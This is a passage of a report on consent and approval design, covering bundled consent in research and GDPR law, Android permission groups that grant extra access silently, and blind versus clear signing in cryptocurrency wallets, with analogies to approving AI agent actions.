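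Donors disagree about which model they want. In the Nigerian discussion groups described in *Qualitative study of knowledge and attitudes to biobanking among lay persons*, half of the participants favoured broad consent, a quarter a restricted form and a quarter tiered consent. One supporter of broad consent cited faith in the research, while someone who preferred tiered consent wanted the researchers to come back, "because you may be doing something that will not favour me." That request is closer to specific consent, so participants may have understood the labels somewhat differently. Another supporter of broad consent would give it only after the health ministry had approved the research.

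People's consent decisions also depend on how many options they are offered. *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* reviews studies of people who had gone through a consent procedure, including a series of projects at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston that showed this effect. A donor who picks "cancer research only" from a list of categories might have said yes to everything if the form had offered only yes and no. It is hard to say which answer better reflects what the donor wanted, and the review warns against turning such preferences directly into ethical rules.

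Observers seem to accept consent as valid when the person giving it has received only fairly general information. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a woman called Jane had validly consented to give her eggs to research. On a scale where 7 meant strong agreement, they averaged 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when it was broad and 4.87 when she had received none. Broad information was enough to put the average well into agreement. Even with no information, the average was above the middle of the scale, which fits poorly with O'Neill's view. But participants were judging someone else's consent to a single kind of donation, and their answers don't show what donors themselves understand.

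### The European rule on bundled consent

European data protection law has unusually explicit rules about bundling consent. These rules cover the processing of personal data, not approvals of agent actions in general, and they apply when an organisation relies on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for processing such data. But they address the same problem, in which one click has several effects.

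Article 7 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets four conditions:

1. The controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.
2. If a written declaration also concerns other matters, the request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from them, easy to find and in plain language.
3. The person can withdraw at any time, as easily as she consented, though this doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.
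4. Anyone judging whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether a contract or service was conditional on consent to processing that it didn't need.

The requirement of a separate choice for each purpose comes not from Article 7 itself but from the recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide how courts and regulators interpret the articles. Under Recital 32, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count, and when processing has several purposes, the person should consent to all of them. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be freely given if the person couldn't consent separately to different processing operations where separate consent was appropriate, or if a service depended on consent that it didn't need.

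The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, advises in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that an organisation seeking consent for several purposes should offer a separate opt-in for each. In one example, a retailer makes a single request for consent to email customers marketing and to share their details with other companies in its group. The EDPB considers this consent invalid because the customer can't accept one purpose and refuse the other.

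Recital 43 mentions separate "operations", but the EDPB separates consent by purpose, so several operations can share one consent if they serve the same purpose. This keeps the number of questions manageable, but it would suit the developer's release poorly. Someone could describe the commit, upload, deployment and email as four operations with one purpose, releasing version 2.4, and again ask for a single approval covering all four. The EDPB partly guards against this by treating vague purposes such as "marketing purposes" as usually too general. But even a precise purpose can cover effects that differ greatly in whom they reach and whether anyone can undo them.

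The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a real bundle in *Planet49* (2019). In 2013 the gaming company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had two checkboxes under the address fields. The first was empty by default. Ticking it allowed sponsors and partners to contact the player with advertising, and a link from it opened a list of 57 companies. The second was already ticked and allowed Planet49 to place cookies that tracked the player's browsing for advertising. Players had to tick the first box to enter the lottery, but they could still enter if they unticked the second.

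The CJEU held that the pre-ticked box didn't produce valid consent to the cookies, because consent requires active behaviour and a player might never have noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as consent to the cookies either. Consent must relate specifically to the processing in question, and a court can't infer it from what the person wanted for other purposes. This reasoning is close to O'Neill's argument about opacity, though the court based it on the wording of a directive. The court also required clear information that lets users easily determine the consequences of consenting, including, in this case, how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them.

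In *Planet49*, the CJEU declined to consider whether the company could make advertising consent a condition of entering the lottery, because the German court hadn't referred that question. The judgment is good authority that a click on one thing isn't consent to another, but much weaker authority on whether an organisation may require both.

In the release example, these rules would protect the customers more than the developer. The customers' email addresses are personal data, and if the company needed consent to email them, only the customers could give it, however well the prompt described the email to the developer.

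The law may also change. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a proposal that would let organisations process personal data without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest, to develop and operate AI systems. The proposal isn't law yet, and Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

### Four tests

These sources yield four questions to ask about each effect of an approved action: was the effect disclosed, was it separable, could the person refuse it without losing the rest, and was it material to the decision?

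An effect counts as disclosed if the request describes it in terms the person being asked can understand. Because consent is opaque, it isn't enough that an expert could work out the effect from the description. If a prompt showed the release script's file name, only someone who knew the script would know about the email. Less important details can go one layer down, as O'Neill suggests, but we would need experiments with real prompts to learn whether people open that layer, or read the first one.

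Whether effects can be separated depends on the action, not on how the prompt presents them. A surgeon can't remove an appendix without making an incision, so asking about the incision separately would offer the patient a choice that doesn't exist. Other effects can be separated in only one direction. The company can publish version 2.4 without emailing anyone, but an email announcing it makes little sense unless the company publishes it. Even when effects can be separated, each doesn't necessarily need its own prompt, since every added question is a burden on the person approving.

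People have to be able to refuse without an unrelated penalty. The EDPB gives the example of a lifestyle app that works without access to the phone's motion sensor but becomes less useful when a user withdraws consent to that access. It counts this as a penalty, so the consent was never valid. A shopper who withdraws consent to profiling and goes back to receiving general discounts is not penalized in this way, because she loses only what depended on the profiling. Similarly, the developer should be able to refuse the announcement email and still keep the release.

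An effect is material if knowing about it could have changed the answer. Without this test, the other three would require a question about every log file, but it is the hardest to apply. *To Consent or Not to Consent to Screening, That Is the Question* notes that on a subjective standard, disclosure should be adapted to the preferences of the person deciding. Whoever writes a prompt rarely knows those preferences. Materiality can also depend on details nobody has checked, such as whether a scratch file contains a password.

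A refusal doesn't have to pass the four tests that apply to a yes. *Contentment is not consent* points out that an objection has moral and legal force even when the person couldn't have given valid consent, because someone who refuses is only declining to let others act on her. If the developer clicks no because she has misread the prompt, the release still has to wait.

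## What did mobile phones teach about grouped permissions?

From its first version, Android, Google's phone operating system, made people accept or refuse all of an app's permissions together, such as permission to read their contacts or use the camera. Google has since split up these decisions and changed when people make them. It also sorted related permissions into groups, so one approval can still grant several permissions.

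### One list and one answer

Until Android 6.0 arrived in 2015, Android users approved an app's permissions when they installed it. The developer declared the permissions in a file called the manifest, and Android listed them just before installation. The list was an open bundle, and the user had to accept all of it or cancel the installation.

Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that few people read an app's list of permissions before installing it. They asked 308 Android users what they had looked at before their last download, and 17.5% mentioned permissions. Because people may overstate how careful they are, the researchers also watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the 24 they could classify, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know about it. With so few people, the true share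 who look could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, so the close match with the survey is partly luck.

Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location until she saw how many did. About 90% of apps came with a permission warning, and Felt and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired of the warnings.

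Reading the list didn't guarantee understanding it. In a quiz on what particular permissions allow, only eight of 302 people got all three of their questions right. A correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers contained something right. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly answered that it lets an app place calls, but 27 thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that people read the heading and guessed the rest. An approval prompt like "Publish version 2.4?" is similar to that heading, but doesn't list the specific actions it covers.

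The permission list helped some people. A fifth of participants in the laboratory study could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

### Asking at the moment of use

Since Android 6.0, apps have had to request the riskier permissions while running. The Android Open Source Project explains that this gives people more context and stops apps from reaching private data without consent. Apple's iOS already used pop-ups to ask for permissions while an app was running. Google's current developer guide, *Permissions on Android*, recommends asking as late as possible. For example, a messaging app should wait until someone presses "Send audio message" before requesting access to the microphone.

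The change also made it easier to refuse one permission without losing the rest, which the old list didn't allow. Someone who doesn't want an app to use the microphone can now usually say no and keep the app. Google tells developers to switch off only the feature that needs the permission and not to nag the user.

A person who grants a permission at a sensible moment may still object to how the app uses it later. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to record when and in what circumstances apps used protected resources. They gathered 27 million data points from 36 people, then interviewed them about which uses they would have liked to deny. At least 80% would have prevented at least one. Apps make so many requests that one objection is unsurprising, and it is easier to object in an interview than when a refusal might break an app.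 Still, the result shows that most of these people had objections they could not express through the single decision at installation.

People still accept most permission requests when prompted at the moment of use. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017), 157 participants accepted 84% of requests over six weeks. This alone doesn't show that they weren't paying attention, since someone who has just pressed "Send audio message" has a good reason to allow the microphone.

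People still had trouble understanding permissions. The new prompts made it clearer when an app wanted access, but they described permissions more briefly than the old list had, so people learned less about what the app would get. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* by analysing people's actual permission settings and surveying users. According to *Navigating Permissions*, a summary by their university, UC San Diego, they found several common misconceptions, and the system left users uninformed about what permissions allow and what risks they carry.

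### How one yes admits the rest of a group

Android puts related permissions into groups to minimise the number of dialogs people see, according to Android Developers. For instance, the permissions to read and send text messages belong to the same group. The dialog's text refers to the group, and Google warns developers that permissions can move between groups without notice.

Google's account of the changes in Android 8.0, also on Android Developers, shows how the groups work. Suppose an app's manifest lists permissions to read and write shared storage, and the person agrees when the app asks to read. Under the older rule, the system also granted permission to write at the same time, which Google describes as incorrect. For apps built for Android 8.0 or later, the system grants only permission to read, but if the app later asks to write, the system grants that immediately without a prompt.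 Under both rules, the app can end up with both permissions after the person answers one question.

An app can also add a permission in an update, long after the person said yes. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) describes an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes. A later version requests permission to send messages, and Android grants it without asking the user. If someone malicious has bought the app by then, they can use it to send texts to premium-rate numbers.

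To see how often apps gain permissions this way, they compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps from 2013 to 2025. In 17% of these apps, a later version added a permission from a group that an earlier version already used. The most common addition in the phone group occurred 26,430 times, when apps that could already read the phone's status added permission to place calls.

Akanji and colleagues got the 17% by reading manifests, which don't show whether any particular person had granted the first permission. For almost a quarter of the apps, the two versions came from different app stores, so perhaps no phone ever updated from one to the other. The number of apps gaining permissions in a year also fell from about 22,000 around 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 in 2022–2024. (The yearly counts evidently leave some apps out, since thirteen years at the peak rate would give only 286,000,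 fewer than the total of 381,026.) But the mechanism still works. The researchers installed test apps on phones running Android 16, granted one permission and then updated the apps to add another from the same group. Android granted the added permission without showing a dialog in all nine groups they tested.

Few of the apps that gained permissions were malware. At least 20 antivirus programs flagged 1.63% of them, against 1.29% of all the apps compared, and most of that gap disappears after controlling for the number of permissions each app declares.

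A permission can do harm only if the app uses it. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of about 2.9 million app versions, found that apps used over 56% of the permissions they had received automatically, and that most app descriptions didn't explain why. Calciati and colleagues also inspected apps by hand and found some that leaked people's location, contacts, call history and emails using permissions nobody had knowingly given.

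People can't easily undo a permission that an update adds to a group they already approved. According to the Android Open Source Project, Settings typically shows a whole group as granted if the app holds any permission in it. Akanji and colleagues found that Android 16 has a single "Photos and videos" switch. If a user allows photos and an update adds videos, she can only keep both or lose both.

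Google has dealt with some of the worst combinations by redrawing the groups. In 2018 it moved the call log out of the phone group, and Google Play restricted which apps could read call logs and text messages. By 2020, additions in those two groups were 80% below their 2017 level, though it is unclear how much of that drop came from the Google Play rule. A later split, in Android 13 in 2022, worked less well. It introduced separate permissions for images, video and audio, but left the old, broad storage permission in a group that an app could enter with permission for images alone. Recorded additions in the storage group rose from 1,073 that year to 8,159 in 2023.

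Access can also spread from one app to another. An app with permission to read contacts may copy them into its own database and protect that database with a permission its developer defined. Unless the developer chooses a stricter setting, Android grants such a permission to any app that requests it, without telling the user. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one could access the other's data this way. They built test apps to imitate 39 of the pairs, and all 39 retrieved the data, most often contacts or login credentials. In many cases, the code that accessed the other app's data came from a bundled library, so the developer of the app containing it may not have known about it.

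### The case for fewer questions

Google has a serious reason for grouping permissions. If people see too many prompts, they may stop reading them, and an extra prompt for sending texts would then protect nobody. In an experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and buttons of a consent dialog. Polite requests reduced consent, although research in social psychology had led them to expect an increase. Button labels that made clear the decision was voluntary also reduced it. People consented more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement.

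*Trained to accept?*, which reports the experiment, explains the result by saying that years of compulsory licence agreements had taught people to click through anything similar. That history wasn't observed in the experiment, so the explanation is an inference, but it fits the pattern well. It also implies that people can carry a habit from one product to another, and that a designer can't fully prevent this by keeping prompts rare.

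Separating the choices doesn't help much if another button lets people accept them all at once. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) studied cookie dialogs that listed several purposes. People who also saw a default button for accepting all of them agreed to more purposes than the control group. They also remembered their choices less accurately and regretted them more often.

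Notifying people when an app gains permissions might be a middle course. Akanji and colleagues built an app that sends a notification whenever an update adds a permission to a group the user has already approved. On one phone with 214 apps, it sent 23 notifications in 96 days, about one every four days. That rate is bearable, but the trial didn't examine whether people would read the notifications.

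### Grants that expire or cover less

Since 2019, Google has mostly narrowed what each approval covers. Before Android 10, an app that could use a person's location while open could also use it in the background. Android 10 made apps request background access separately. Android 11 added "Only this time" for location, camera and microphone, and began resetting permissions for apps that nobody had used for a few months. Refusals can last longer. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, if someone refuses a permission twice, the app can't show the dialog for it again. By contrast, Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` lets users save an approval but not a refusal.

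Android 14 let people choose particular photos instead of giving an app their whole library, and the app's access to the chosen photos eventually expires. But according to Android Developers, an app that was already allowed to read all of someone's photos and videos keeps that access when the phone upgrades, and even an old storage permission turns into full access to both. The broadest approvals therefore stay in place unless people change them.

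### Making the choice the permission

Another approach is to infer permission from how a person uses a feature, without asking a separate question. *User-Driven Access Control*, a 2012 paper by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, proposed that the operating system do this. Each resource, such as the camera, has a small control that apps can embed in their own screens. When the person presses the camera control, the system gives the app the access that the press implies. The app can't press the control itself, because the system accepts only a real user action. Microsoft's patent on the idea, also called *User-driven access control*, describes the press as conferring "implicit permission".

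Pressing a camera button is much better evidence of consent than silence. The design depends on the button having a clear meaning, so the app must not be able to disguise the button.

Suppose someone wants to send a friend one picture of her dog through a messaging app. The access the app gets depends on which of Android's designs she is using.

| Design | What she does | What the app can read |
|---|---|---|
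| Permission list, as of 2011 | Accepts the list and installs the app | Every photo, whatever the list showed |
| Storage prompt, Android 6 to 12 | Allows access | Every photo and other shared files |
| Image prompt, Android 13 | Allows access | Every photo, and videos too if the app later asks for them |
| Selected photos, from Android 14 | Chooses the dog picture in the permission dialog | That picture, until access expires |
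| Photo picker | Taps the dog picture | That picture |

The first row is odd because any app at the time could view and even edit the photo library without a permission, as Felt and colleagues discovered while marking their quiz. Even someone who read the whole list carefully wouldn't have learned that.

The last row comes closest to user-driven access control. She taps the attachment button, and the app opens the system's photo picker. She chooses the picture of the dog from her library, and the system passes it to the app. The app gets only what she selects, according to Android Developers' *Photo picker*. Apple presented a similar picker for iOS in 2020. It needs no permission because it runs in a separate process from the app, according to the documentation for Mob, a toolkit for building apps. She never answers a permission question, but her decision is more precise than any of the earlier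 prompts allowed. The picker doesn't control what the app does with the picture afterward, so the app could send it to an advertiser as well as to her friend.

Developers don't always choose the narrow option when a broad one is available. Mob's template for new Android apps, for example, declares permission to read all images and videos. Google has therefore started to use its app store's rules to limit broad access. Google Play first restricted the broad photo and video permissions, according to the Android Developers Blog (2025), and then turned to contacts. The old contacts permission "often granted apps more data than necessary", Walker (2026) wrote in *Contact Picker*. From 28 October 2026, Google Play (2026) requires apps that don't need the whole contact list to use a picker. Developers who say their apps do need it must justify this in a declaration, according to the Android Developers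 Blog (2026).

In Android 17, an app can include a location button that the system draws, with a fixed icon and a label from a set list, such as "Share precise location". Clifford and Rulhania (2026), in *Redefining Location Privacy*, argue that people make clearer choices when they decide at the moment they act. However, according to Android Developers' *Request session-based location access with the location button*, pressing the button can still open a permission dialog, and approval covers the whole session rather than one reading of the location.

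### What carries over to agents

A phone permission gives an app access to a resource. A user who lets an app send texts is deciding whether to trust it with that ability, whatever messages it sends later, and she can revoke the permission. When she approves an agent's tool call, she authorizes one particular action. The harness may be able to show her exactly who will receive an email, which a phone's permission prompt can't do. But it may not be able to identify everything a command will do, and she can't always undo the action afterwards.

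The evidence on attention should carry over fairly well to AI agents, because it concerns people more than phones. People who tired of permission lists had much the same task as someone approving her fortieth shell command of the day, though we can't tell from the studies how quickly she will tire of it.

The problem with grouping applies to agents too, but additions are harder to detect. The developer's year-old rule for the release script works like a permission group, since it also allowed the email step her colleague added. On a phone, the colleague would have had to declare the new permission in the manifest, and a simple program could have detected it by comparing two lists. A release script has no manifest, and ordinary shell commands don't declare their effects.

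User-driven access control is the hardest part to transfer to agents. It requires the user to do something that shows precisely what she wants, but people use agents largely to avoid performing each action themselves. The developer's nearest equivalent to tapping the dog picture was typing "let's get 2.4 out", which doesn't identify any files or recipients. If she had to pick the inputs for every step, the agent would have little left to do.

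It could still work for the email. The harness could open the customer list in a window that the agent can't alter, let her choose the recipients, and send only to those she picked. If she closed the window without choosing anyone, the rest of the release could go ahead, as long as someone had first moved the email step out of the script.

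## What did blockchain wallets teach about signing what you cannot read?

A cryptocurrency wallet is a program or device that stores a private key, the secret that proves control of an account. To use the account, an application sends a request to the wallet. The wallet displays the request, and the person approves it by letting the wallet sign with the key. On Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments, one signature can authorise a long series of actions that nobody can reverse. Wallets have often displayed these requests as raw code, and the industry calls approving a request without understanding it "blind signing".

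### What one signature sets off

An Ethereum transaction contains a destination, an amount of ether (the network's currency) and a block of data. If the destination is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, the data selects one of its functions and supplies the inputs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* that four bytes, computed from the function's name and input types, identify the function. A wallet that doesn't decode these bytes can only show `0xa9059cbb` instead of "transfer".

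The contract can call other contracts, which can call more, and the original signature covers all of it. Someone who only wants to exchange one token for another may set off a dozen transfers. *TxSum* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied 187 complex transactions and counted an average of 12.7 token transfers in each. It excluded transactions with fewer than five transfers or more than thirty, so ordinary payments are much simpler.

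The network checks that the signature is valid, but it can't check whether the signer understood the request. Once the transaction is on the blockchain, no bank can refund it. Qin and Duan (2026) therefore point out in *What I Sign Is Not What I See* that one misunderstood signature can cause a permanent loss. The signer can't undo any of the transaction's effects, whereas the developer who released version 2.4 could have undone some of the release's effects, though not the email.

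### Swapping 100 tokens

Most tokens on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20. (ERC and EIP numbers label public proposals for Ethereum standards.) Before an exchange contract can take a user's tokens, the user must call the token's `approve` function, which records an allowance stating who may spend the tokens and how many. The exchange then collects tokens with `transferFrom`, and can do so again later without another signature until it has used up the allowance.

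Suppose a user has 5,000 tokens and wants to swap 100 of them. The application asks for an allowance of 2²⁵⁶ − 1, the largest number the field can hold, and the user signs. From then on, the most the exchange can take at any moment is

`min(balance, allowance − tokens already taken)`

| Moment | User's balance | At risk with an allowance of 100 | At risk with an unlimited allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
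| Before the swap | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| After the swap | 4,900 | 0 | 4,900 |
| After the user buys 20,000 more | 24,900 | 0 | 24,900 |

The user wanted to hand over 100 tokens but has put the whole balance at risk, including tokens bought much later. An unlimited allowance is a standing grant that remains in force after the task it was meant for, like the developer's year-old rule for the release script.

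Applications ask for unlimited allowances because each new approval costs the user a network fee and another click. Wang and colleagues found 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021, and 60% were unlimited. All 22 applications they examined asked for unlimited allowances. Across those applications and nine wallets, only five interfaces let users change the amount and three explained what an approval does. These figures suggest that many users never made a real choice about the amount, though the data is more than five years old and doesn't show how wallets behave today.

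Some applications have abused the allowances deliberately. In 2020, UniCat promised high returns to people who deposited a token called UNI, then used their unlimited allowances to take even the UNI they hadn't deposited. An honest application can also expose its users if its contract has a flaw, and they might have no reason to think about their approval until the tokens are gone. In 2021, a hacker exploited a flaw in an application called Furucombo and stole over $15 million in tokens that users had approved. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti et al., 2025) puts total losses from such flaws at more than $65 million. The researchers searched all of Ethereum for contracts with the same weakness and confirmed that attackers could exploit 410 of them.

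### Permits and batches

A permit grants an allowance through a signed message instead of a transaction. The user pays no fee, and the token contract records the allowance only when the application later submits the message to the blockchain. Websites also ask people to sign messages to log in, so a permit can look like a routine request. Qin and Duan note that users can't easily trace what such a message will do. A shared contract called Permit2 extends permits to tokens that don't support them, and a single Permit2 message can grant allowances for several tokens.

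With batching, one signature can cover several operations. ERC-5792 gives applications a standard way to send a wallet several calls in one request. EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account, which has a key but no program of its own, borrow the code of an existing contract. The account can then combine several operations into one atomic transaction, in which either all of them succeed or none does. Ethereum has supported EIP-7702 since May 2025, according to *ACP-209*, a proposal by Buttolph, Schlosberg and colleagues to bring the feature to another blockchain.

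Batching can make the user safer. A wallet could combine an allowance of exactly 100 tokens with the swap that uses it up, leaving no allowance for anyone to exploit later. The user would no longer need a separate approval each time, which would remove much of the reason for unlimited allowances. However, the application may put something else in the batch, and the user can only approve or reject the batch as a whole.

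The signature that sets up EIP-7702 also approves much more than any single batch. After the user signs, calls to the account run the borrowed code, so the user has to trust a whole program. The authorisation can apply to every compatible blockchain if its chain ID number is zero. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (2025) counted over 150,000 authorisations and uses of them, across more than 26,000 addresses.

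### From code to plain language

Before EIP-712, applications could ask a wallet to sign an arbitrary string of bytes, a method Qin and Duan describe as deprecated because of its high risk. An EIP-712 message consists of named fields, so the wallet can label the contents "spender", "value" and "deadline". In an unlimited permit, the spender is a 42-character address and the value is a 78-digit number. The display is accurate, but few people could tell from it what they were agreeing to.

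*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a file called a descriptor, which tells wallets how to present a contract's functions. One part specifies the contract addresses the descriptor applies to, another supplies facts such as the token's name and number of decimal places, and a third gives the wording for each function. The wallet can then show a transfer call as "Send 100 USDT" with the recipient's name (USDT is a digital dollar issued by Tether). Showing requests this way is called clear signing.

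Sourcify, a project that publishes and checks the source code of contracts, includes the descriptor for USDT in its *Introduction to ERC-7730*. With this descriptor, if an allowance is at least half the largest possible number, the wallet replaces the figure with a word, "Unlimited" by default. This would have helped the user who wanted to swap 100 tokens. But if the application requested a trillion tokens, the wallet would show the figure, even though that allowance is also effectively unlimited for someone with 5,000 tokens.

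A descriptor's author can also mark a field so that wallets never display it. One of the standard's examples describes a function that takes a permit and then makes another call. The screen has the heading "Execute with permit" and shows the second call under the label "Swap", but the descriptor excludes the permit itself, so the user doesn't see who gets an allowance or how large it is. If a call contains another call that the wallet has no descriptor for, the wallet may show only a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the data, from which a person can't work out what the inner call does.

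Short summaries can mislead users more subtly. In another of the standard's examples, a Permit2 message grants allowances for several tokens. According to its one-sentence summary, the spender may spend "multiple tokens" until a certain date. That date is the deadline for submitting the signature, and each allowance has its own expiry date, which could be much later. The separate fields show the amounts and the correct dates. However, the standard requires wallets to display either the sentence or the fields, and only recommends making the fields available when the sentence is shown.

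For a batch of actions, Castillo and colleagues suggest joining the summaries with "and". In one example, the user approves 2,000 digital dollars for an exchange, swaps them for at least half an ether and creates two digital collectibles. This is an open bundle, and anyone who doesn't want the collectibles has to refuse the whole request. Wallets may also shorten a long summary and let the user expand it. If the collectibles come last, they could be cut from the first screen, and the open bundle would become a hidden one for anyone who didn't expand the summary.

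### Who writes and checks the descriptions

Castillo and colleagues expect an application's developers to write its descriptors, because they know best what their contracts do. But developers also have the strongest motive to make a request look harmless. Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing*, the Ethereum Foundation's announcement of the system, that anyone else can contribute descriptors too. Independent reviewers can sign a statement, called an attestation, that a descriptor is accurate, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust.

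Sourcify stresses that a descriptor's presence in the public registry doesn't mean it is safe or that anyone has approved it. An attestation is stronger evidence, but it covers only the description, not the contract. An accurate descriptor for UniCat would have shown users that they were giving UniCat an unlimited allowance, but not that UniCat intended to use it.

Contributors to the standard's discussion thread, *EIP-7730*, disagreed about what should happen when a contract turns out to be malicious. One argued that reviewers could withdraw their attestations, so that wallets would stop showing the friendly description. Another objected that wallets would then treat a known threat like any contract that nobody had described, and proposed a separate "removed - malicious" status. The second position seems right, since a user who often sees requests with no description has little reason to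 be alarmed by one more.

Reviewing descriptions of contracts makes sense because many people use the same contract and its code usually stays fixed. The developer's release script belongs to one company, and her colleague added the email step without telling anyone. Someone would have to describe the script, get another person to check the description, and repeat both steps after every edit. A shared registry looks more practical for widely used commands and services.

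### Listing the balance changes in advance

Transaction simulation does not rely on anyone's description of the transaction. Before the user signs, the wallet or a service it uses runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and lists the results. For the swap, the list might show 100 tokens leaving the account and 0.04 ether arriving. The list also includes transfers made by contracts further down the chain of calls, even contracts the user has never heard of.

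A list of balance changes can still miss the most important effect. Granting an unlimited allowance moves no tokens, so the list would be empty. Peng and colleagues treat approvals and changes of ownership as separate from token transfers and require their explanations to mention both. A permit is even harder to preview, because signing it doesn't create a transaction to run. A simulator can show what submitting the permit would do, but it can't predict how the spender will use the allowance afterwards.

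The result can also change between the simulation and the real transaction. Other people's transactions may go through first and move the price or empty the exchange's reserves. A contract can check the time or block number and act differently a minute later, and some contracts have a fixed address but run code that their owner can replace. In the notation Wang used for the git hook, the simulation computes E(c, σ), where σ is the state when the user sees the prompt, but the transaction runs in the state at the time of execution. This is one reason software can't always list an action's effects in advance.

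Ethereum offers some protection against this. The user can sign a swap that must return at least 0.039 ether, and if the price has dropped too far, the contract cancels the swap and the user keeps the tokens. The network enforces that minimum, while the simulated 0.04 is only a prediction. An agent's harness usually can't cancel an action this way. If the release script emails 12,000 customers instead of 1,200, the harness can stop the script, but it can't take back the messages already sent.

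### The Bybit theft

Around 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in digital assets from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). According to Peng and colleagues, Bybit's operators approved a malicious transaction that looked harmless in their interface. Bruikman lists the theft among the losses that blind signing contributed to.

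The developer's prompt was accurate but incomplete. The Bybit signers' screens didn't show them what they were signing, so reading those screens more carefully wouldn't have revealed it. They needed an accurate description from a source independent of that interface. Bruikman notes that people sometimes check high-risk transactions on a separate device, but that the device often shows the details in a format only specialists can interpret.

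Requiring several people to sign doesn't solve the problem if they all rely on the same false information. Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost over $50 million in October 2024. Revoke.cash, a service for cancelling token allowances, reports that the signers thought they were approving safe transactions when they were handing over ownership of their shared wallet. Transferring ownership moves no tokens by itself, so even an accurate list of balance changes could have been blank.

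Clear signing is meant to help in cases like these by showing readable text on the device that holds the key. Ledger, which makes such devices, explains that the text is an extra display layer that doesn't alter the transaction, and that the device itself verifies it. Bruikman describes the aim as "What You See Is What You Sign", an older principle in computer security. Clear signing could have stopped either theft only if the device had a reliable descriptor for that call and the signers noticed that the two screens disagreed.

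### Tests with wallet users

Before building their own display, Qin and Duan surveyed 50 wallet users, three quarters of whom had more than a year's experience. When reviewing a request, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at the expiry time or which blockchain the request was for. Most (64%) mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, while 32% relied on data from the contract.

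In a second study, 30 people looked at imitation wallet screens and decided whether to sign. They rated an unlimited allowance as much riskier than an ordinary one (4.33 versus 2.93 out of 5), but almost as many would have signed it (12 versus 13). With so few people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that recognising a risk doesn't always lead someone to refuse it.

For the main experiment, Qin and Duan recruited 128 experienced users and assigned half to a copy of the popular wallet MetaMask. The other half saw the same screen with a plain-language summary, highlighted details and a coloured risk label. Everyone decided whether to approve each of six requests, which experts had sorted by risk.

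| Request | Experts' rating | Signed with the ordinary display | Signed with the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low risk | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low risk | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium risk | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium risk | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant an unlimited allowance | High risk | 36.5% | 9.8% |
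| Phishing request | High risk | 32.7% | 17.7% |

With the ordinary display, people often refused harmless requests, and about a third signed each of the two dangerous ones. The explanations reduced both kinds of mistake, and among the dangerous requests they helped most with the unlimited allowance. But they also made people less willing to move or swap tokens, a legitimate operation that the interface marked as medium risk. Several participants complained that they didn't know why a request had that rating.

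The experiment doesn't show whether participants understood the requests or just followed the warning labels. The explained version marked dangerous requests in red, and participants mentioned these warnings more often than the summaries. One worried about relying on them: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation." The sample size is unclear. Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but some of their statistical tests cover only 103 people, and every percentage in the table fits groups of 52 and 51. They don't explain what happened to the other 25. Participants also had no money at stake.

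Peng and colleagues tested explanations written by a team of language-model agents. They divided 20 active users into two groups and showed each person five malicious and five harmless transactions. One group saw an ordinary blockchain explorer, a website that displays transaction data, and the other saw the same explorer with the explanations added.

People with the explorer alone rejected 36% of the malicious transactions, while people who also had explanations rejected 88%. The group with explanations wasn't more suspicious of everything, since it rejected 8% of harmless transactions, compared with 12% for the explorer-only group. It also identified the actual threat in 72% of cases, compared with 28%. Identifying the threat is better evidence of understanding than rejecting the transaction, though ten people per group is a very small sample.

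These results would be hard to match in a wallet. The system worked from complete records of transactions that had already run, whereas a wallet would have to use a simulation. The system took an average of 39 seconds to explain a complex transaction, and experts judged only about 75% of its explanations of individual transfers faithful to the record. A wrong explanation could reassure someone who would otherwise have refused, and the study included too few attacks (five) to show how often that would happen.

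### Clear signing in late 2026

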